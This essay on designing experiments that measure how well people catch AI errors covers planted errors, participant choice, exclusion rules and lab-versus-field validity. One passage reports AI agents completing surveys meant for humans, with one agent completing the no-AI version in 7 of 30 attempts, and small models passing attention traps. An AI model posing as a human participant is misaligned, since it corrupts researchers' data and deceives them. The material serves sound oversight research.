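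Most experimental economists accept hiding a study's purpose but not lying about it. Gneezy reports that *Experimental Economics*, the field's leading journal, won't consider papers that involve deception. In practice, the rule forbids false statements but lets researchers withhold their hypothesis or what other groups see.

Vernon Smith's reason for the rule against deception was that lying is immoral. The rule also has practical benefits, because participants who doubt what they read may also doubt that they will get paid, and their suspicion can carry over to other researchers' experiments. Gneezy describes a study in which Jamison, Karlan and Schechter deceived some participants and told them so afterwards. Fewer of them came back for a second study, and many of those who did behaved differently. Gneezy still prefers to weigh the harms and benefits of deception case by case, especially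 online. In oversight experiments, the harm is serious because overseers can't decide whether checking is worthwhile unless they believe the stated error rate and payment rule.

Planted errors make it easy to break the rule by accident. An experimenter who has changed a date in an AI's answer can't truthfully present the result as the AI's own work. The instructions could instead say that an AI wrote the answers and that the researchers then added mistakes to some of them, without identifying which ones. Eckel and Wilson did something similar in an experiment Gneezy describes. Their participants knew they were playing a game against both real and simulated opponents, and earned money only for the games against real ones. In an oversight experiment, it is simpler to pay for decisions on both edited and unedited answers, so that overseers gain nothing by trying to tell them apart.

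Telling participants that "An AI wrote every answer" is misleading if the experimenter told the model to insert the mistakes. The statement is literally true, but participants will probably assume that the AI made the mistakes by itself. Economists disagree about such cases. Researchers can easily add that they asked the AI to include some mistakes. They can also avoid the problem by using only mistakes the model made by itself, as long as the instructions don't suggest that it is wrong this often in ordinary use.

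Overseers who know that someone has edited the answers may look for signs of editing instead of checking whether the claims are true. To measure this effect, the experimenter can tell one group only that 25% of the answers are wrong, and tell another group that researchers planted some of the errors. Both statements are true. At the end, the experimenter should tell everyone which answers were wrong, especially if the errors concerned medicine or the law.

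## Choosing participants and making sure they do the work themselves

Students and online workers are cheap and easy to recruit, so most research on how people use AI relies on them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance on AI advice, found that 20 of 22 used laypeople or online workers. Half of the research teams acknowledged that this limited their conclusions. An employer's own reviewers may know far more than these participants, or have different reasons to be careful. A newer problem is that unsupervised participants can have a chatbot check the AI's answers for them and still collect the bonus.

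### Students, online workers and professionals

The case for online workers goes back to *The Online Laboratory* (Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser, 2010), which pointed out that nobody has to travel, that online workers are more diverse than students, and that people already working for money tend to treat an experiment as a job. Students are easier to supervise because they can come to a laboratory. Professionals know the subject, but there are few of them and their time is expensive.

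| Participants | Cost | Skill | Motivation | Questions they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | Moderate, plus a room and staff | Similar to one another, seldom expert | A few dollars matter, but they may want to please the researchers | Does pay or a time limit change how people check? |
| Online workers | Lowest | Varied and hard to verify | Paid by the task, so they gain by finishing quickly | Which display helps ordinary users more? |
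| Professionals | Highest | Know the subject | Professional pride, since small bonuses mean little | How many errors get past reviewers in this job? |

At the 25% error rate of the running example, comparing two groups takes about 142 people in total. Paying each of them for an hour would cost $2,130 for online workers at $15 an hour, or $21,300 for doctors at $150 an hour. Doctors would also need larger bonuses. A two-minute check takes $5 worth of a doctor's time, so the bonus for a correct decision would have to be $20 to make checking worthwhile for the money alone. In practice, experimenters rely partly on professionals' wish to do the job well.

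### Whether experts catch more errors

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student and judged whether it was effective praise, usually with an AI's verdict on the screen. The AI was right 80% of the time. The table averages the results across the four ways of displaying the AI's verdict.

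| | Tutors | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 70% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 72% | 76% |
| Wrong AI verdicts rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Right AI verdicts rejected | 18% | 11% |

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its right verdicts. Both groups' rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4, so the tutors were more suspicious but no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Their extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right verdict. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading it would have been more accurate than either group.

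The tutors may not have had much of an advantage to begin with. They were 22 years old on average, everyone had taken a short course on effective praise, and the two groups did about equally well without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. In that study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group gave the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced group 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20% of the time and the most experienced group 46%. An experiment with only correct suggestions would have found almost no difference between the groups.

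Students seem to be especially easy to mislead. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%, and they often left their own ratings unchanged even after spotting a problem.

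The skill that helps people oversee AI can be quite narrow. In the experiment on coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more Python skill oversaw the agent more effectively, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* and found that experts more often steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its output. So a short test on questions like those in the main task, taken without AI help, is a better guide to skill than a job title.

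Experimenters also can't assume that experts supply the ground truth. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) hired medical experts and fact-checkers through Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to judge the same 834 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions. The two groups agreed on 73% of the passages. Where two medical experts saw the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time. But each judged about 89% of the passages to be wrong, and two people who did so at random would agree 80% of the time. Most of the passages were ones on which earlier reviewers or an AI had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary answers is probably higher. Still, an experimenter who uses professionals as overseers needs an answer key that doesn't rest on one other professional's opinion.

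### When an AI does the participant's work

In 2010, Horton and colleagues thought computers were unlikely to turn up as participants, partly because online labor markets made new members pass a test to prove they were human. To test how far this has changed, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight standard real-effort tasks to 23 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model tried each task 20 times, working from a screenshot like one a participant could take. Only an exact answer counted as correct.

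| Task | Average accuracy of the 23 models |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding the two numbers in a grid that sum to 10 | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Transcribing distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of symbols | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | 27.2% |
| Solving a small Sudoku | 25.0% |

The averages understate the threat, because a participant needs only one good model. The two best models each averaged 82.5% across the tasks. Someone who picked the best model for each task would average 93.1%, including 85% on counting zeros and 85% on Sudoku. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model was profitable to use. After subtracting the cost of running the model, a participant would earn between $2.66 and $3.92 on average for 20 attempts at a task, out of a possible $5.

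Even these figures are probably too low. Belotti and colleagues limited each answer, including the model's reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and two minutes, and counted anything longer as wrong. A Sudoku can take a lot of reasoning, and a participant with a chatbot doesn't face the same limits. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and the much stronger ones released since may be able to do tasks that those could not. Before each study, the experimenter should give the exact task to the best current models, without a tight limit on length.

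Belotti and colleagues recommend tasks that depend on perception, such as counting zeros, but the best model they tested had already reached 85% on that task. They also suggest comparing results with and without pay, since promising the models money didn't change their accuracy. This test is weak because people's slider scores barely respond to pay either, and if higher pay leads more participants to use a chatbot, scores will rise with pay even though nobody is trying harder. Their third suggestion is to look for signs of learning and fatigue, which people show and models don't. But one person's accuracy across 40 accept-or-reject decisions varies too much by chance to show such a pattern clearly.

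### Aided and unaided checking

An experimenter studying oversight has to decide whether to measure checking with or without AI tools, because many reviewers may use such tools to check AI output at work, and scalable oversight often depends on them. In a study of effort, by contrast, a participant who uses AI spoils the data.

If participants can choose whether to use a chatbot, the experiment measures an unknown mix of assisted and unassisted performance. Suppose people catch 50% of errors by themselves and 80% with a chatbot. If 40% of them secretly use one, the detection rate is 62%. If a warning about AI mistakes increases that share to 60%, the detection rate rises to 68%, and the experimenter will wrongly think the warning made people more attentive.

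Experiments that let participants check answers with AI help should also report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had answered wrongly, a gain that could be due to chance. An overseer who asks a similar model for a second opinion may also get the same mistake back.

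To study how well people check AI output with an assistant's help, the experimenter can give everyone the same assistant and record what they ask it. Participants then have less reason to use their own. It is harder to keep participants from using outside AI tools in a study of unaided checking.

### Keeping other AI tools out

Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) checked responses to a 2025 survey about drones for signs that participants had used AI to write their answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the choice of platform mattered a great deal. They suspected nobody in another group of 50 Prolific participants who had promised not to use AI, but with groups this small, the drop from 8% could easily be chance. The request also seems to deter some AI agents that fill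 in surveys by themselves. Xu and Malkin tested three such agents on the version with the request. Google's and Anthropic's never completed it, while Perplexity's did so in 7 of 30 attempts.

Supervision is more reliable. In a laboratory, the experimenter can collect phones and block chatbots. Blocking the whole internet would also stop people from looking up facts, so the experimenter should then supply stored copies of the sources. Online, participants can record their screens or use a browser that locks out other programs, though neither prevents them from using a second device. People who know they are being watched may also check more carefully than they otherwise would.

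Records of pasting and typing worked well in the drone survey, where participants wrote their answers. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or who pasted something for every written answer. But an overseer who clicks "accept" or "reject" has nothing to paste, and one who copies a claim may be putting it into a search engine, as a careful checker should. The experimenter could ask for written reasons, preferably for a few decisions chosen at random from both acceptances and rejections. If only rejections required reasons, people would reject less to save time.

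Blocking participants from pasting text can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried this on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation.

Trap items are questions that only an attentive person should get right, such as an instruction to choose a particular option. Passing them no longer proves that a person is answering. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that even small, freely available models passed the traps in a mock survey every time. Failing a trap is still some evidence of AI use. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a comprehension question, compared with 91% of the other participants. Xu and Malkin think some of the suspected users relied on AI for the written answers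 and clicked through the rest without reading.

### Paying people to admit using AI

Researchers can also ask participants at the end whether they had help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) asked about web searches, notes and other people, and promised full credit whatever the answer. Such a promise removes the penalty for honesty without rewarding it. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's participants on Prolific denied using AI, including those who had raised suspicion.

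In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 people to write captions for 20 images and paid $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. The half who knew that ChatGPT would grade them pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the half who expected a human grader. The researchers did not block pasting because doing so might have given people the idea of cheating.

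Almog and colleagues first asked participants whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 said yes. They then offered $1 to anyone whose answer matched the result from AI-detection software, and 29 said yes. Those 29 included half of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 captions, and 13 people who had never pasted anything.

The payment rewards participants for correctly predicting whether the software will flag any of their captions, which is not quite the same as rewarding them for telling the truth. If the software wrongly flags 5% of captions that people write themselves, someone who wrote all 20 without help has a 64% chance of at least one flag, so she would do better to predict a flag. Someone who used AI once and expects the software to miss it would do better to predict no flag. In an oversight experiment, clicks leave no text for the software to examine, so the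 method works only if participants also write explanations. It is most useful for estimating how common AI use is, and is too inaccurate to justify refusing anyone's pay.

### Comprehension checks and exclusion rules

Before the paid task, experimenters can ask overseers a few questions to check that they understand the job, such as what they earn for rejecting a correct answer or which tools they may use. People who answer wrongly should get an explanation and a second try. Professionals need these questions too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people with expertise in the subject were supposed to oversee an AI that graded tests, but most began by grading the tests themselves. Experimenters who want overseers to choose which grades to check have to tell them so.

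Experimenters then have to decide whose data to leave out. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, 57% had excluded some, 27% had kept some with a label, and 14% had kept some without any special treatment. Researchers who choose an exclusion rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

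Excluding careless people can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose 80% of overseers are careful and catch 70% of errors, while the rest catch 10%. The overall detection rate is 58%, but it rises to 70% if the experimenter excludes the careless overseers. The 58% figure is more relevant to an employer whose reviewers are sometimes careless.

The comparison between two displays can go wrong in the same way. If a tedious new display raises the share of careless overseers from 20% to 35%, the detection rate falls from 58% to 49%. If the experimenter then excludes every careless overseer, both groups score 70% and the results no longer show the harm. The most damaging rule would be to exclude people who accept every answer or miss a blatant planted error, because the experiment is meant to count those failures.

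Attention checks also misclassify people. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) discusses an experiment in which participants read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% passed each question, but only 66% passed all three. If an attentive person has a 93% chance of passing each check, about one in five attentive people will fail at least one.

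Nakamura and Imai propose using the pattern of passes and failures on three checks to estimate how many people were really attentive and how large the effect was among them. The method assumes that, among people who are equally attentive and have the same recorded characteristics, those who pass one check are no more likely than the others to pass another. A few inattentive participants who let an AI answer every check would break that assumption.

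Screening people before assigning them to groups is safer, because the new display or payment then can't affect who passes. Some checks have to come later, such as whether people understood the instructions for their own group. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) used this check, with exclusion rules registered in advance. The remaining participants in the two groups were similar in initial accuracy, confidence and self-rated expertise, but the groups could still have differed in how carefully people read.

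The experimenter should therefore report results both for everyone and for only the people who passed. *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility* (2026), an experiment on how people judge politicians, did this with three preregistered rules, which kept 93.7%, 100% and 93.5% of the sample, and included a table showing how many people each step removed.

A similar approach suits suspected AI users. If the experimenter suspects 10 of 100 overseers, and the other 90 catch 60% of the errors, the unaided detection rate for the whole group is between 54% (if the 10 would have caught nothing by themselves) and 64% (if they would have caught everything). Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 60% and assuming that people who hand their work to a chatbot would have checked as carefully as everyone else.

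## Whether laboratory results hold in real deployments

Suppose the overseers in a well-run experiment catch 60% of an AI's errors in a one-hour session. An employer wants to know whether its own reviewers, who do this work every day with no researcher watching, also catch 60%. Economists have argued for years about whether results from their laboratory experiments hold outside the laboratory, and much of that argument applies to oversight experiments.

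### The economists' debate

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, name five influences on behavior that often differ between the laboratory and the outside world. These are moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, the way people select themselves into a study, and the stakes. In their model, a person chooses an action a to maximize

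M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

W is the action's effect on a person's wealth, and M is its moral cost or benefit to them. Both depend on the stakes, v. M also depends on n, the strength of any social norm against the action, and s, how closely other people are watching.

An overseer may feel slightly guilty about accepting an answer she hasn't read, especially when a researcher is watching. In the running example, a check that always leads to the right decision earns her 2.5 cents on average (a 25% chance of gaining 10 cents). If checking is as unpleasant to her as losing 6 cents, she won't do it for the money alone. She will check, though, if accepting an unread answer in front of a researcher feels as bad as losing 5 cents. If it feels only as bad as losing 1 cent when she is alone at work, she won't check there. At 40 cents per correct decision, a check earns her 10 cents on average, so she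 checks in both settings. A researcher's presence therefore affects checking most in experiments that pay little.

Levitt and List's best evidence comes from List's experiments with dealers in sports cards, whose value depends on small flaws that ordinary buyers can't see. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. When a dealer thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded or was unlikely to come back, he gave hardly any better quality for a higher price.

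In another experiment Levitt and List cite, 46% of participants gave away at least $3 of $10 under ordinary laboratory conditions, but only 16% did so when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Other researchers' data cast some doubt on that result. Both examples concern generosity, and Levitt and List expect scrutiny to distort behavior most where morality plays a large part. Finding errors also takes skill, and being watched can't give an overseer knowledge she lacks, so scrutiny should inflate her effort more than her ability.

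Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that "realism" is the wrong test. They write any outcome as a function of all its causes:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

If Y is the detection rate and X₁ is a new display, the effect of the display generally depends on all the other causes of Y, including the pay, the error rate, the time available and the reviewers' skill. This is true wherever the experimenter measures it. The effect is the same everywhere only if it simply adds to the effects of the other causes and grows in proportion to X₁. A card show is another set of conditions, so a result from it may not hold in a third place any better than a laboratory result would. Likewise, a field study of reviewers at one bank could be a poor guide to reviewers at a hospital.

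Falk and Heckman also answer specific doubts about stakes, scrutiny and self-selection. They report that people in a laboratory still repaid generosity when the sums equaled three months' income, and they point out that most everyday decisions involve small amounts. They note that people are often observed outside the laboratory too, and that experimenters can vary how anonymous participants are. They add that self-selection also affects field experiments. These are good answers for conditions an experimenter can vary in an afternoon, but they don't help much with the effects of doing a job for three years.

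*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) also describes how Colin Camerer, the experimental economist whose review of incentives appeared earlier, distinguished experiments that aim to inform policy from those that aim to discover general principles. In his view, only the first kind has to predict behavior in a particular setting, so it makes little sense to criticize the second kind for failing to do so. He also found no evidence that experiments designed to resemble a particular setting give the wrong answer about it.

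Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with him about general principles, which they think ought to apply outside the laboratory. But they argue that most experiments are meant to establish only the direction of an effect, not its size. The direction carries over under much weaker conditions than the size does. Increasing the variable under study must always move the outcome in the same direction, and no difference between the two settings may reverse that effect. They know of no case in which the differences that Levitt and List describe have reversed an effect.

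Some differences between the laboratory and the field have reversed results, and Kessler and Vesterlund give two examples. Charity auctions in which every bidder pays raised more money than other methods in the laboratory but less in the field, where potential donors could stay away. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody buys. These auctions earned less than sealed-bid auctions in a laboratory, where the price dropped by 1% or 2% a second, but more in a field study, where it dropped by about 5% a day. When Katok and Kwasnica later slowed the price drop in a laboratory, Dutch auctions earned more there too.

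A similar reversal could easily happen in oversight. Suppose a one-minute check with the old display finds 60% of errors, and a two-minute check with a new, more detailed display finds 80%. With unlimited time, the new display is better. But if reviewers have 40 minutes for 40 answers, they can check all 40 with the old display and only 20 with the new one, so switching to the new display lowers their detection rate from 60% to 40%.

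### The same effect in both settings

A worker's output tends to rise when a co-worker becomes more productive, and economists have measured this effect often enough in both laboratories and workplaces to compare its size. Across 11 laboratory studies, a 1% rise in the co-worker's productivity raised the worker's own by roughly 0.15%. Across 23 field studies of fruit pickers, cashiers, physicians and others, the figure was roughly 0.11%. The difference has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points, so it could be due to chance, but the true laboratory effect could also be twice the true field effect.

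The true effect also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 around an average of 0.12. If the effects follow a normal curve, nearly a quarter of them are negative, so someone who applied one laboratory's result to one workplace could get even the direction wrong.

Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, compared laboratory and field results in 12 sets of parallel studies on various topics. The rank correlation between the two was 0.73, so interventions with larger effects in one setting tended to have larger effects in the other. They warn that researchers choose which comparisons to make and which to publish, so the true agreement may be lower. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, think strong conclusions will require more field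 experiments designed to connect with laboratory ones.

In *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, Shearer (2004) tested the effect of pay in a field experiment with nine tree planters at a British Columbia company that normally paid by the tree. Each man worked some days at a piece rate of 17 to 20 cents per tree and an equal number at a fixed daily wage, in random order. Over 120 working days in total, the planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. After allowing for differences between plots, Shearer estimated the gain from piece rates at 20%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

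The planters worked equally long days under both kinds of pay, like the card coders who had to stay for ten minutes, yet pay clearly affected how much they planted. One likely reason is that planting is exhausting, so holding back is attractive even to someone who can't leave. Another is that Shearer compared a piece rate with no piece rate, and the key-pressing experiment also found its largest effect in that comparison. The gains on the three plots were 20%, 31% and 8%, so the size of the effect varied even within one company. Tree planting also differs from oversight because trees are easy to count and the company checked that they were planted properly, whereas reviewers who work faster for a piece rate may just be reading less.

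### How working conditions change detection

Reviewers at work may be more or less careful than participants in an experiment. A missed error at work can hurt a patient or lose a company a client, which should make a conscientious reviewer more careful than a participant who loses 10 cents. But most reviewers are on a salary, and Shearer's results suggest that a fixed wage lowers effort, though nobody has measured how much it lowers detection. When the work is routine and its consequences are remote, conscientiousness may not offset the effect of a fixed wage, so it is safer to assume that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors than participants in a well-paid experiment.

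A heavier workload should lower detection because reviewers must leave some answers unchecked. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to review an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops didn't measure detection, so the expected decline is mostly inferred from the time available per answer.

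People who oversee an AI for a long time can learn where it tends to fail, which should help them catch more errors. They can also get bored and come to trust the AI during long runs of correct answers, and research on rare errors suggests that both lead to more misses. Slider scores rose over ten rounds, but no laboratory session lasts long enough to show whether people catch more or fewer errors after a year.

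Reviewers at work seldom get the feedback that many experiments give after each decision, so they may catch fewer errors. The feedback they do get may also be lopsided, because a colleague whose correct report was sent back will complain the same day, while a missed error may never be noticed. Reviewers who hear mainly about their false alarms will probably learn to accept more reports.

In an experiment, rejecting an answer needs only one click and always takes effect, whereas at work it may require a written objection or a manager's approval. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. If a reviewer notices 6 of 10 errors but objects to only 4 because each objection takes ten minutes, her measured detection rate is 40%, even though she notices errors as well as she did in the laboratory.

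Accountability should raise detection if managers ask about missed errors, and lower it if they ask mainly about delays. The evidence for this is indirect. Levitt and List describe a British fruit farm where workers paid according to their relative performance held back for their colleagues' sake, but only when those colleagues could see them. People seem to do what those watching them want, and some managers mainly want work finished quickly.

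Deployed AI is also updated, and what reviewers learned about the old model's weaknesses may then mislead them. They will probably catch a smaller share of errors until they learn the new model's weaknesses. If the update makes errors rarer, they also have less reason to check. A persuasive AI would probably reduce detection further, since single advisers talked many judges out of correct answers in the experiment on COVID-19 claims.

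Real deployments have one advantage over experiments in which a single overseer reviews 40 answers, because several people oversee the AI in different ways. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who reviews single outputs from the developers who monitor the system's behavior over weeks and the compliance staff who enforce rules. Someone who looks at thousands of decisions together may notice that an AI rejects too many women, which no reviewer could see in one case.

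### Studies closer to practice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which each received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their earnings depended on how many sums one of their hires had solved, or how much one of their borrowers had repaid.

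Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. Their instructions included a warning that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. They followed its advice as often as the group with the fair AI followed theirs, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias in people's choices but not nationality bias.

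The Commission's accounts differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that they were equally likely to follow either kind of AI. Both can be true if overseers seldom followed either.

The payment rule also makes this weak evidence about vigilance. Participants earned money for picking productive or trustworthy applicants, and the generic AI predicted this better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy against 85%). Anyone who rejected its advice to be fair therefore risked earning less. The same conflict probably exists at work, since participants in follow-up interviews and workshops put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues' findings thus match those of laboratory studies in which unclear instructions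 limited what people could achieve. Being professionals did not by itself make their participants a safeguard against a bad AI.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters were professionals doing a familiar task, but they still became less careful with a better AI. This result fits the laboratory finding that people check less when errors are rare.

Professional tennis offers evidence from real, high-stakes work, though there the machine oversees the people. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied umpires before and after top tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule their calls. The umpires made fewer mistakes overall, which supports the idea that accountability increases care. But they also called more balls in, so they called fewer good balls out and missed more balls that were out. The researchers estimated that the umpires cared 37% more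 about wrongly calling a ball out once Hawk-Eye could correct them. This matches the laboratory evidence that a change in conditions can shift people's decision threshold as well as their accuracy.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, a pattern that accept-or-reject experiments can't capture.

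Experienced users gave fewer approvals, as the checking condition predicts for people who find that most steps are fine. They also interrupted more, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight, although someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Nobody had a ground truth for which actions were harmful, so we can't tell from the data how many harmful ones went unnoticed. The experienced users are also a selected group, because people who disliked the agent had stopped using it.

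### Planting known errors in live work

An employer can get a ground truth by adding known errors to the ordinary workload. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was fake. For AI oversight, the employer would insert the AI's past errors into a small share of new answers and remove them after the reviewer's decision.

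The main choice is how many errors to plant. Suppose 25 reviewers each handle 200 answers a day for 20 days, 100,000 in total, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If the reviewers catch about 60% of the planted errors, the figures are as follows.

| Share of answers with a planted error | Error rate the reviewers face | Planted errors in the month | Standard error of the team's detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
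| 0.1% | 1.1% | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 6% | 5,000 | 0.7 points |

Planting errors in 1% of items doubles the error rate and therefore the value of each check, which may make reviewers more careful. Planting them in 0.1% hardly changes the job and still gives a usable estimate of how well the team catches errors, but each reviewer would see only four planted errors, too few to measure individual performance.

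The detection rate for planted errors also helps to estimate how many real ones get through. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and 600 real ones, there were probably about 1,000 real errors, of which 400 escaped. This estimate assumes that both kinds are equally hard to catch. If reviewers catch only 40% of the real errors, there were 1,500 and 900 escaped. The employer can test the assumption by having experts recheck a random sample of accepted answers, but with 400 errors among nearly 100,000 answers, the experts would have to recheck about 250 to find one error.

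The most serious risk is that a planted error reaches a customer or a patient. If reviewers accept 400 of 1,000 planted errors and the software that should then remove them misses 1%, four will get through to real use. With agents, the employer should plant errors only in actions that can't take effect until after the review, or in a copy of the system. The employer also needs to label the planted errors in its records, so that nobody later trains a model on them or counts them as failures of the AI.

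Reviewers deserve to know that some errors are planted. Shearer kept the tree planters unaware of his experiment and had them told, falsely, that the company hadn't agreed on a price for some of the land. Keeping the work normal was a sound scientific aim, but the case against deceiving participants applies to employees too. The employer can tell reviewers about the practice without identifying the planted errors. Telling them probably makes them a little more vigilant, which is a benefit if the practice is permanent.

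Planted errors can also damage the work they measure. If managers punish reviewers for missing them, reviewers will protect themselves by rejecting more correct answers, or warn each other about the planted errors. Reporting results by team reduces that pressure. Revealing each planted error immediately, as airports do, teaches reviewers what to look for and keeps them from blaming the AI for the error, but it also changes their later behavior. An employer who wants to measure ordinary performance should wait until the end of the study to reveal the errors.

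### Running one task in both places

With planted errors, researchers can run the same test in a laboratory and a workplace. An employer could randomly assign half of its reviewers to judge a set of answers in a quiet session, with a bonus for each correct decision, and mix the same answers into the other half's live work. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable. Coppock and Green found that laboratory and field studies nearly always use different people. Only one of the studies they reviewed tried to draw both groups from the same pool at random, and it succeeded only partly.

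Bringing professionals into a laboratory doesn't by itself ensure that the results will hold in real deployments. *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* reports that bridge, poker and soccer professionals showed little sign of using their experience when they played simple strategic games in the laboratory, although an earlier study of soccer players had found the opposite. Reviewers in an oversight experiment should therefore see their usual screens and their own company's material.

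If the results differ, the experimenter can add workplace conditions to the laboratory one at a time, as Katok and Kwasnica did with the auction clock. Suppose reviewers catch 75% of errors in the laboratory and 45% at work. If a realistic time limit lowers the laboratory figure to 60%, and then replacing the bonus with a flat fee lowers it further to 50%, those two conditions account for 25 of the 30 points. Giving reviewers more time would therefore probably help more than giving them a new display.

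Forecasting is a stricter test of whether laboratory results carry over. Before anyone looks at the workplace data, the experimenter writes down a predicted detection rate, such as 45% with a likely range of 35% to 55%, and the reason for each adjustment to the laboratory figure. Managers who haven't seen the laboratory results make their own predictions. If the true rate is 42%, the experimenter was off by 3 points, while someone who assumed the laboratory's 75% would have been off by 33. One accurate forecast could be luck, but if experimenters do this for ten workplaces and their forecasts are no closer than the managers' guesses, the laboratory results add nothing to what employers already know.
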